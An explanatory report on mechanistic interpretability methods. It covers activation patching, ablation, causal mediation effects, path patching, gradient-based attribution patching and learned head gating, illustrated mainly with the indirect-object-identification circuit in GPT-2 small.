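# Attributing a neural network's behaviour to groups of components and testing which task variables each group responds to

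## What does it mean to attribute a behaviour to a group of components?

A neural network computes its outputs using numerical weights set by training, and nobody has written down what any particular weight is for. Mechanistic interpretability studies these internal computations. Much of this work is attribution, in which researchers pick one behaviour of a network, such as completing a certain kind of sentence correctly, and look for the internal parts that produce it. In a language model they usually find a set of parts, which they sort into groups, and then they ask which features of the task each group responds to. Such an attribution makes a causal claim, that the behaviour would change if the group's activity changed, and usually also an interpretive claim about what the group does.

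### Heads, MLP layers and the residual stream

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each position, a head takes a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones, and adds the result to the vector at that position. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. Researchers have tested many of these methods on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers and 12 heads in each.

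Heads and MLP layers do not pass their outputs directly to one another. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and each later part takes its input from that sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as the sum of the original token vectors and the outputs of all previous layers. After three layers, for example, the stream holds

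h₃ = h₀ + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + (attention₂ + MLP₂) + (attention₃ + MLP₃)

where h₀ is the vector for the token itself and each attention term is in turn a sum over the heads of that layer. After the last layer the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

This additive form lets a researcher handle each part separately. Programmers usually implement a layer's heads by joining their outputs and multiplying them by one large matrix, which makes the heads look inseparable. Elhage and colleagues show that this is mathematically equivalent to giving each head its own matrix and adding up the results. Each head therefore contributes a vector that a researcher can record, subtract or replace without changing the other terms in the sum. A component is any part that a researcher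 can intervene on separately in this way, usually a head, an MLP layer or a single unit.

The separation has limits. Each layer rescales the stream before taking it as input, and the scale depends on the whole sum. For a fixed input, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) approximates this rescaling as a reweighting of the components' contributions. More importantly, changing one head changes the sum that later components take as input, which changes their outputs too.

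### One sentence and its variants

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied GPT-2 small on thousands of unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which a model should complete with "Mary". They chose these sentences partly because a simple rule solves them, which is to output whichever of the two names occurs only once. The model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

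The usual measure of such a behaviour is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found an average of 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure to most others. A component that raises both logits equally doesn't change the difference. The measure is also close to linear in the residual stream, so the components' contributions to it roughly add up. But the difference grows when the logit of "John" falls, so merely damaging a model that favoured "John" can look like a gain for "Mary".

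A task variable is a feature of the input that an experimenter can change on its own. In the example, the identity of the answer is one variable, and its position in the opening clause is another. To study a variable, researchers pair the original sentence, called the clean prompt, with a counterfactual prompt that differs from it in a chosen way. The table adapts a list by Heimersheim and Nanda to the example.

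| Counterfactual prompt | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | Which name is the answer, and where it stands |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | Which name is the answer; it still stands first |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | Where the answer stands; the name is the same |
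| When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to | Mary or John | Whether any name occurs twice |
| When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to | Alice or Bob | All the names, and whether any occurs twice |

The prompt in the top row differs from the original by one word but changes two variables, so the smallest edit does not always isolate a single variable.

### Patching and ablation

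Patching means replacing a component's activation with the value it takes on another input. The researcher runs the model on the counterfactual prompt and stores the outputs of the chosen components, then runs it on the clean prompt with the stored outputs replacing the originals. All later layers compute as usual from the altered stream. If the logit difference changes, the replaced activity affected the answer. Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, from clean to counterfactual, and the two directions can give different results.

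A patch can reveal only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components that deal with the leader's identity but misses any that establish that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing in both runs. Similarly, no patch between the prompts in the table would detect a component that registers "a name comes next", however much the model depends on it.

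Ablation removes a component's contribution. The simplest version sets the output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the output's usual level. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, so they replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This erases the information about which name occurs twice and preserves the grammar. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) note that the replacement value significantly affects which components appear influential. A claim that a head matters is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what replaced the head's output.

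### Why study groups?

A circuit is the set of components, and the connections between them, to which researchers attribute one behaviour. A group is a subset of a circuit's components that researchers treat as doing one job. For example, Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads for the Mary and John task and sorted the heads into seven classes. Causal theory doesn't require the unit of study to be small, and Mueller and colleagues allow it to be a neuron, a head, a full layer or some grouping of these.

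One reason to work with groups is that the task takes several steps. The model has to detect that "John" occurs twice before it can exclude "John" and copy the remaining name to the output. In GPT-2 small, different heads perform these steps in successive layers, and patching a single head can damage the answer without revealing which step failed.

Redundancy is the other common reason. Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the answer to the output, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the removal with its own set-up and found that the margin changed by 0.28 from an original 2.57. When the same three heads were removed together with eight known backups, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual damages. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers a different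 explanation for part of this, in which some heads already push against the copying heads in the intact model, and what looks like repair happens because they no longer have anything to push against. Under either explanation, removing one head at a time gives a poor idea of what the heads do together.

Redundancy varies between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tests vision-language models on images that conflict with what the models have learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads flipped answers, and in 85.5% of those cases ablating any single head alone would not have flipped the answer. In the smaller PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

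A more basic reason why single heads are often the wrong unit may be that later layers take in the sum of the heads' outputs. Training therefore constrains the sum but leaves fairly open how the heads divide the work. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* tests this with transformers trained on artificial data for which the correct computation is known. Some heads specialised in one part of the computation, some shared a part with other heads, and some contributed to several parts. A head could look uninterpretable by itself even when the heads together carried out a precise computation.

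Larger groups are not necessarily better. Mueller and colleagues point out that one could take the entire network as a single unit and "explain" everything. An attribution to a group also depends on the components the researchers left intact. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that performs the task given working MLP layers. They did not intervene on MLP layers when they built the circuit, and the model could no longer do the task once they removed all MLP layers after the first.

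### Containing, responding to and using a variable

Researchers often write that a group "encodes" or "represents" a task variable, which can mean at least three things. The group may contain information about the variable, so that someone who saw only the group's activity over many prompts could predict the variable better than chance. The group's activity may respond to the variable, changing when the variable changes and everything else stays fixed. Or the group's effect on the network's answer may depend on the variable. Each of these can be true without the other two.

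Suppose that in a set of prompts, "John" occurs twice in every sentence about a store and "Mary" occurs twice in every sentence about a park. A group that responds only to the place then contains information about the repeated name. However, if we change "John gave" to "Mary gave" but keep the store, the group's activity stays the same. The group also might not affect which name the model predicts.

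Suppose a group outputs whichever name comes first, and the variable is the position of the answer. Swapping the names in the opening clause changes the group's output from "Mary" to "John", so the group responds to the variable. Over many sentences with randomly drawn names, however, knowing that the group outputs "Mary" doesn't help predict whether the answer is the first name or the second. The output also has no effect on the answer if no later component takes it as input.

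Finally, a group could add one unit to the logit of "Mary" on every prompt. Its activity never changes, so it neither contains nor responds to any variable. Yet it increases the margin of the right name over the wrong name by one unit when the answer is "Mary" and decreases it by one unit when the answer is "John". Ablating the group would therefore have an effect that depends on the answer. Patching its output between the two kinds of prompt would have no effect, because the output is identical in both. A group is best said to "use" a variable when patching does have an effect, that is, when the group carries the variable's value towards the answer.

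GPT-2 small provides an example of use in this stronger sense. Wang and colleagues took four heads that steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, and patched in their outputs from counterfactual prompts that swap the first two names, such as "When John and Mary went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary" in both prompts, but the average logit difference between the right name and the repeated name fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now favoured "John". The patched outputs carried the position of the repeated name, which is first in the counterfactual prompt. The first name in the clean prompt is "Mary", so the copying heads avoided the right answer. When the researchers kept the positions and changed the names at random, the logit difference fell only to 2.45.

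### Why a correlation is not enough

The standard way to find out what activations contain is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a variable from them. Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) identifies the main limitation of this method, which is that the probe is separate from the model, so its success doesn't show whether the model uses the same information. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a small network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no effect on the output.

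They also describe what an intervention can test instead. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and our hypothesis is that one location holds the sum of the first two. We can run the network on 4, 5, 6, store the activity at that location, and insert it into a run on 1, 2, 3. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This test is much more demanding than measuring a correlation, because the hypothesis has to predict the exact output of a run that would never occur naturally.

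Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied both probes and patches to an image model trained to count objects. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from activity at the objects' positions with over 90% accuracy, but patching that activity no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes could recover little about the count from those positions, yet moving the activity at one object's position from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. This second mismatch is perhaps less clear-cut, because the probes had to choose among ten counts, which is harder than telling 1 from 2, and patches on images with more objects often fell short of the full count. The middle layers may well hold a rough count that the probes' scores understate.

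Language models show a similar gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B as it judged statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. They used a separately trained network to split the model's activations into directions called features, then compared the features a truth probe relied on with those the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing features on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. On held-out statements the difference narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. Using the probe to find features the model uses was therefore better than choosing at random, but it was not reliable.

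A component can be dispensable even when its activity looks purposeful. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports that two heads in the same layer of TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data, concentrate their attention equally sharply. Ablating one had a large effect, but ablating the other had almost none.

Interventions also have a limit, because a successful patch shows that something in the transferred activity changed the answer, but not what it was. Wang and colleagues could attribute the effect to position because they chose prompts in which the position changed and the names kept their roles. If they had only changed "John gave" to "Mary gave", the answer's identity and position would have changed together, and the same four heads could have seemed to carry either one.

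## How is the share of a behaviour that passes through a component measured?

The usual method is causal mediation analysis, which comes from statistics and separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, explain it with an example from Judea Pearl. A drug gives some patients a headache, these patients take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. Mediation analysis measures how much of the drug's effect on health goes through the aspirin.

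The drug is the treatment, the aspirin is the mediator and the patient's health is the outcome. In a neural network, the treatment is the change from the counterfactual prompt to the clean prompt. The mediator is the activation of a component or group, and the outcome is a number computed from the network's output, such as the logit difference. Networks are easier to study than patients because a researcher can run the same network on both prompts, and can also run it on one prompt with an activation from the other. A doctor can't observe one patient both with and without the drug, let alone give the patient the drug with the amount of aspirin they would have taken without it.

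### Total, noising and denoising effects

Let a be the clean prompt and a′ the counterfactual prompt. M(a) and M(a′) are the component's activations on them, and Y(a) and Y(a′) are the outcomes of the two ordinary runs. Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome when the network runs on the clean prompt but the component's activation comes from the counterfactual prompt. Y(a′, M(a)) is the reverse. Three effects follow:

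- total effect = Y(a) − Y(a′)
- noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))
- denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

The noising effect is how much of the behaviour disappears when this component alone gives the output it would give on the counterfactual prompt. The denoising effect is how much of the behaviour appears when this component alone gives the output it would give on the clean prompt.

Suppose the answer is "Mary" on the clean prompt and "John" on the counterfactual prompt, and the outcome in every run is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

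| Prompt | Source of the component's activation | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 3 |
| Counterfactual | Counterfactual | −1 |
| Clean | Counterfactual | 2 |
| Counterfactual | Clean | 1 |

The total effect is 3 − (−1) = 4. The noising effect is 3 − 2 = 1, and the denoising effect is 1 − (−1) = 2. So the component's share of the behaviour is 25% by noising and 50% by denoising, even though the component, the prompts and the network are the same in both. Both figures are valid, and both accounts add up to 4. If we count 1 for the component, the remaining 3 is the change in the outcome, from −1 to 2, when the prompt changes and the component stays at its counterfactual value. If we count 2 for the component, the remaining 2 is the change in the outcome, from 1 to 3, when the prompt changes and the component stays at its clean value.

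Papers use the name "natural indirect effect" (NIE) for different quantities. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, point out that Pearl used it for what this report calls the denoising effect. Tyler VanderWeele calls that quantity the "pure indirect effect" and uses "natural indirect effect" for the noising effect. Vig and colleagues follow Pearl, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow VanderWeele. In the example above, the NIE would therefore be 2 in one paper and 1 in the other.

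Sign conventions also differ. In their survey, Mueller and colleagues subtract the patched outcome from the unpatched one in an equation, and do the opposite in a diagram on the same page. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, take the absolute value, so their scores don't distinguish a component that helps the answer from one that hurts it. "Clean" is also only a label, and swapping the labels of the two prompts would turn every noising effect into a denoising effect with the opposite sign. The safest way to compare two papers is to check which prompt the network ran on and which prompt supplied the activation.

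### Two early applications

Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models in a study of gender bias in GPT-2. They gave the model prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" as the next word by the probability of "she". For the "nurse" prompt, these probabilities were 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They expressed effects as proportional changes, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the part of this effect that passes through a neuron, they ran the model on the "nurse" prompt with that neuron set to its value on the "man" prompt. With "man" as the treatment, this is a denoising effect.

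The study used 2,873 such prompts, built from 17 templates and 169 professions. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a version with random weights, so the bias came from training. Patching about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching all of them.

For attention heads, Vig and colleagues used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming" when "she" became "he". Patching the attention weights of 10 heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as patching all 144. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so a well-chosen few could match the whole set. They dropped sentences in which the total effect was negative or small, which left 87 of 160 for this model.

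Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, applied the method to questions such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?" They worked mainly with GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and repeated the experiments on three other models with 2.8 to 7 billion parameters. For each arithmetic operation and each wording, they drew 50 pairs of questions that differed only in the numbers. They patched the output of each attention layer and MLP, one position at a time, from the first question into the second, and measured how much this shifted probability from the second question's answer to the first's.

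Three places had large effects in GPT-J: the first MLP at the positions of the two numbers, attention in layers 11 to 18 at the last token, and the MLPs around layer 20 at the last token. This suggested that attention carries the numbers to the end of the question and that late MLPs then work out the result. But the two questions in each pair differed in both their numbers and their result, so the late MLPs might have been passing on the numbers. Stolfo and colleagues therefore drew new pairs with different numbers and the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. With effects measured on a logarithmic scale, the late MLPs' share of the summed effects of all MLPs fell from 40.2% to 4.4% in GPT-J, and from 33.5–43.2% to 5.8–7.5% in the other three models.

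The scoring formula may explain part of this drop. It averages the relative rise in the probability of one answer and the relative fall in the probability of the other. When the answers differ, a 10% rise in one and a 10% fall in the other give a score of about 0.1. When the two questions have the same answer, the terms nearly cancel, and a 10% rise gives a score of only about 0.005. Small effects therefore count for much less in the second design. However, the formula does not readily explain why the peak among the late MLPs also moved from layers 19 and 20 to layers 14 to 18. The late MLPs also had small shares in tasks that needed no calculation, with 8.7% for retrieving a number from the prompt and 4.2% for recalling a fact.

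Most researchers now measure effects as differences in logits or log probabilities instead of proportional changes. The logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio that Vig and colleagues used. In the nurse example, it rises from about −2.0 to 2.6, so the total effect is 4.6, compared with 92.6 under the proportional measure. Using the logarithm keeps a few prompts with a tiny starting ratio from dominating the average. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, noising has become the default direction. Stolfo and colleagues treated each attention layer as a single component, whereas later work usually separates the heads and often the connections between them. Researchers now rarely patch every component of a large model. They estimate all the effects with less computation and then patch only the most promising components.

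### How the counterfactual prompt changes the question

The two arithmetic experiments patched the same layers in the same way but had very different outcomes, because a patch reveals only what differs between the two prompts. When the prompts contain unrelated numbers, the patch tests whether a layer carries any information that depends on the numbers, whereas when the numbers differ but their result is the same, it tests whether the layer carries information about the numbers other than their result.

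In the nurse example, replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the gender but also removes the profession. A neuron that responds to medical words could therefore have an effect if it also influences the choice of pronoun. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives a cleaner pair, "The manager" and "The managers", where the prompts differ only in grammatical number and the continuation changes from "is" to "are".

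Prompts that differ only narrowly can miss relevant heads. In the Mary and John task, the counterfactual prompt can swap the two names, which reverses the answer, or use three unrelated names. Swapping the names reveals heads whose activity differs between the two answers. Using unrelated names also reveals heads that register that a name occurs twice, which the swap misses because a name occurs twice in both prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the choice of prompts also affects how much the direction of patching matters. They ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by noising and by denoising and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical. It was 0.919 with swapped names and 0.509 with unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15.

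Averaging over a set of prompts can remove an unwanted influence that no single pair could. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that has to say which of two animals is bigger. A component that favours common words will affect the logit difference even if it has nothing to do with size. If half of the prompts ask which animal is smaller, this component favours the right answer as often as the wrong one, and its contribution averages out. Swapping the order of the animals does the same for a preference for recent words. However, real errors in opposite directions can cancel too, which makes an explanation look better than it is.

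### Path patching

Patching a component normally affects every later component that depends on its output, directly or indirectly. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that this method cannot distinguish. In one, component A affects the model's output only through component B. In the other, A affects the model's output directly, and B also takes A's signal as input and strengthens or weakens it. Path patching separates these cases by changing A's output for one chosen receiver and leaving it unchanged for the others.

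Wang and colleagues introduced the technique for the Mary and John task. The sender is an attention head. The receiver is either an input of later heads or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes the logits. The procedure takes four forward passes:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store all activations.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and store all activations.
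3. Run it on the clean prompt again with the sender set to its counterfactual output and all other heads fixed at their clean outputs. Let the MLPs recompute. Record the value that the receiver would now get.
4. Run it on the clean prompt once more with the receiver set to the recorded value and everything else computed normally. Compare the logit difference with that of the ordinary clean run.

Fixing the other heads in the third pass blocks every route from the sender to the receiver that goes through another head. Routes through MLPs stay open, so a "direct" effect in this study could still pass through an MLP.

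Wang and colleagues used the method to work backwards from the output. They first took the final residual stream as the receiver and tested every head as the sender. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 caused a large drop in the logit difference, and these heads turned out to copy the right name to the output. Patching two other heads caused a large increase, so those heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right name. Wang and colleagues then tested what controls the three copying heads. A head compares a query, computed at the current position, with keys computed at the current and earlier positions, and attends where they match. With the copying heads' queries as the receiver, patching four earlier heads caused a drop. These four heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. Ordinary patching would have shown that the four heads matter, but not that they act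 through the copying heads' queries.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the idea to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, in which each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Its output is

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The prompt x appears four times, once for each path from input to output, so we can give each occurrence its own label:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

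We test whether the path through both layers matters by putting the counterfactual prompt in x₃ and the clean prompt everywhere else. To test whether only certain paths matter, we put the counterfactual prompt in all the other paths and measure how much the output changes.

They applied this test to induction, the tendency of language models to continue repeated text the way it continued before. In a well-known explanation, an earlier head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head uses these marks to find what followed the current token last time. In a small two-layer model, the paths in this explanation accounted for 28.2% of what the later heads contributed. Adding paths through other first-layer heads raised the figure to 48.6%. The measure is strict because any deviation from the original model on any token counts against the explanation, even if it improves the prediction.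 Still, the explanation, though correct about the main components, evidently left out much of how they work.

### Gradient estimates

Exact patching needs a separate forward pass for every component and every pair of prompts. This is easy for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but the same model has about 10,000 connections between components, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026). Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

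Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once from the gradient, which is the rate at which the outcome changes as an activation moves slightly from its clean value. The estimate multiplies this rate by the distance that the patch would move the activation:

noising effect ≈ (M(a) − M(a′)) · ∂Y/∂M, with the gradient taken in the clean run

Many papers write the difference in the opposite order, which reverses the sign. The method requires one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass, the same procedure that computes gradients in training. The number of passes is the same for ten components as for a billion.

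*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies the formula to edges, the connections between components. An edge's score is the change in the earlier component's output multiplied by the gradient at the later component's input, and the edges with the largest absolute scores form the circuit. Averaged over three tasks, this method, called edge attribution patching, was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had already found by hand. ACDC is a slower search that tests edges with exact patches.

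The scores themselves were surprisingly inaccurate. On the smallest model tested, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and were too large by about a factor of two. Finding the important edges apparently doesn't require accurate estimates of their effects. Syed and colleagues also acknowledge that the circuits found by hand are an imperfect standard.

The basic weakness is that a gradient describes only small changes. If the gradient is 0.5 and the patch moves the activation by 4 units, the estimate is 2, but the true effect is 1 if the outcome stops changing halfway. Underestimates are worse for a search, because an important component can get a score near zero. Kramár and colleagues identify two common causes, one of which is saturated attention. When a head puts almost all its attention on one token, a slight change in its query makes almost no difference,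 although a full patch could move the attention elsewhere. They correct for this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the steps after that.

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the outcome by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. Overestimating the reduction by about 11% would bring the estimated effect to zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results.

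A version with integrated gradients replaces the single gradient with an average. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes taking the gradient at several points along a straight line between the two inputs. An activation whose gradient is near zero at the start of the line can still get a high score if the gradient is large further along. This takes a forward and a backward pass for every point, which is still far fewer passes than patching every edge exactly.

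In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared attribution patching estimates with the effects of exact patches in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and much less to the patched component itself. Their correction adds a second-order term to account for how the gradient changes in the direction of the patch, and can be applied once or in several smaller steps. The table gives the average error for the five most important heads, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

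| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too costly |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | Too costly |

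The correction works very well in some cases, but a single step made the estimates for Pythia-410M much worse. On factual questions, the errors in both Gemma models stayed above 40% with every method, while in Qwen2.5-1.5B five correction steps reduced them from 41.6% to 32.1%. Such errors can change which components are included in a circuit. In GPT-2 small, one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by exact patching and 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th.

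Another approach is to measure some of the errors directly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt the errors of many components have the same sign. They patched a small sample of components exactly, took the median error and shifted the remaining estimates by that amount. This reduced the average error by up to 26% compared with using the same computing time to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates. Errors also recur from prompt to prompt within a task. Corrections learned on some prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on new factual prompts.

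None of these methods removes the need for exact patches. Kramár and colleagues recommend patching components exactly in order of their estimated effects. This exposes components whose effects were overestimated, but a component with an estimate near zero may never be patched. They therefore also patch random subsets of the remaining components to bound how large any missed effect could be. Even exact effects for every component would not establish what a group does, because accurate scores for separate components don't guarantee that a circuit built from them will reproduce the behaviour, as Zhang and colleagues note.

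## How are components sorted into groups?

Measuring each component's effect separately does not show which components work together. Two heads with equal effects may do the same job, or one may produce input that the other uses. To form groups, researchers therefore add a second criterion, such as where a head attends, when a unit is active, or which other components it connects to. The same head can fall into different groups under different criteria.

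### Tracing back from the output

Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" back from the output. At each stage, they sorted the heads they found by where each head attends and what it writes, which produced seven groups in all. They assumed that heads alike in both respects do the same job.

| Group | Heads | Main attention | Job |
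|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | From the last word to "Mary" | Copy the name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | From the last word to "Mary" | Lower the logit of the name |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | From the last word to the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
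| Induction heads | 4 | From the second "John" to the word after the first | Give the same signal by another route |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | From the word after the first "John" back to "John" | Mark that word as following "John" |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Varies | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The first stage identified the name movers and the negative name movers. To check that the name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated the output each would have if it attended only to a single name. The name's logit was among the five highest in over 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, they reversed the sign of the output, and the figures were 98% and 12%. They suspect that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the training loss when the model is wrong.

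The next stage led to the S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, here John). Their two signals, the position of the first "John" and the name itself, have effects that roughly add up. Across the patches that Wang and colleagues tried,

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed. The name signal t takes the same values, or 0 for an unrelated name. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name.

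S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so information about the first "John" must already have reached the second's position. Tracing that information back led to the duplicate-token and induction heads. Induction heads usually help a model continue repeated text, but in this circuit their output points to the first "John". Patching both groups with a changed position caused at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but not their positions caused less than 8% of that drop.

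To find the backup name movers, Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, repeated the path patching and kept the eight heads with large direct effects, using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers; two others copy both names equally, and the remaining two follow "John". The eight heads share a large direct effect after the removal, whereas the heads in each of the other groups share a role in the intact model.

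To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside it. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit's faithfulness was 87%. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1. Judged by faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would therefore be better, even though it omits two real groups. Removing the same heads from both the circuit and the model reveals the omission. Without the name movers, for example, the smaller circuit has no heads left to copy the answer, but the model still has its backups.

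The 26-head circuit did well on this second test when Wang and colleagues removed whole groups or random sets of heads. However, when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups, so the seven groups evidently do not capture all the ways the heads depend on one another.

The grouping did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of prompts on which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding a mention of "John" instead lowered the share to 0.4%.

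### Learned gates

Tracing requires matched prompts and a new hypothesis at every stage. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, use a method that needs neither. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0, which removes the head, and 1, which leaves it unchanged. The model's own weights stay fixed. Greedy methods add heads to a group one at a time, but here an optimiser adjusts all the gates together to minimise

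L(G) = −Σ log P(y | x, G) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(g)

where x is a prompt, y is the correct continuation, G is the full set of gates and g is a single gate. The first term is small when the gated model gives the correct text a high probability. In the second term, σ⁻¹(g) = ln(g / (1 − g)), which is negative for gates below one half and positive above. A positive λ therefore pushes gates towards 1 and a negative λ pushes them towards 0. Nam and colleagues limit the strength of this push so that it mainly moves gates that make no difference to the first term.

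The push is necessary because a gate near 1 is ambiguous. The task may need the head, or closing the gate may simply make no difference. Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with λ = 0. From there they fit them once with a positive λ, which gives G⁺, and once with a negative λ, which gives G⁻. Each head then gets three scores:

- **Facilitating:** G⁻, which is high if the gate stays open despite the pressure to close it.
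- **Interfering:** 1 − G⁺, which is high if the gate stays closed despite the pressure to open it.
- **Irrelevant:** G⁺ × (1 − G⁻), which is high if the gate goes whichever way the pressure pushes it.

They applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using questions about syntax, common sense and mathematics. For syntax and common sense, about 63% to 65% of heads were irrelevant and about a quarter were facilitating. Mathematics needed more of the network, with 52.6% of heads facilitating.

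The labels were much less stable than these averages suggest. Nam and colleagues fitted the gates ten times for each model and task, with different random seeds. For syntax in the 3-billion-parameter model, 67.9% of heads were facilitating in at least one run, but only 1.5% were facilitating in all ten. For mathematics, the figures were 75.1% and 24.6%. The researchers conclude that the models contain several sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, with little overlap between them.

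Redundancy can produce this pattern. Suppose either of two heads can copy the answer. One run may keep the first head and another the second, because both runs are under pressure to close gates. Each head is then classed as facilitating in one run and irrelevant in the other. Each run yields a group that works, but not the only such group. The heads kept in every run might not be able to do the task at all.

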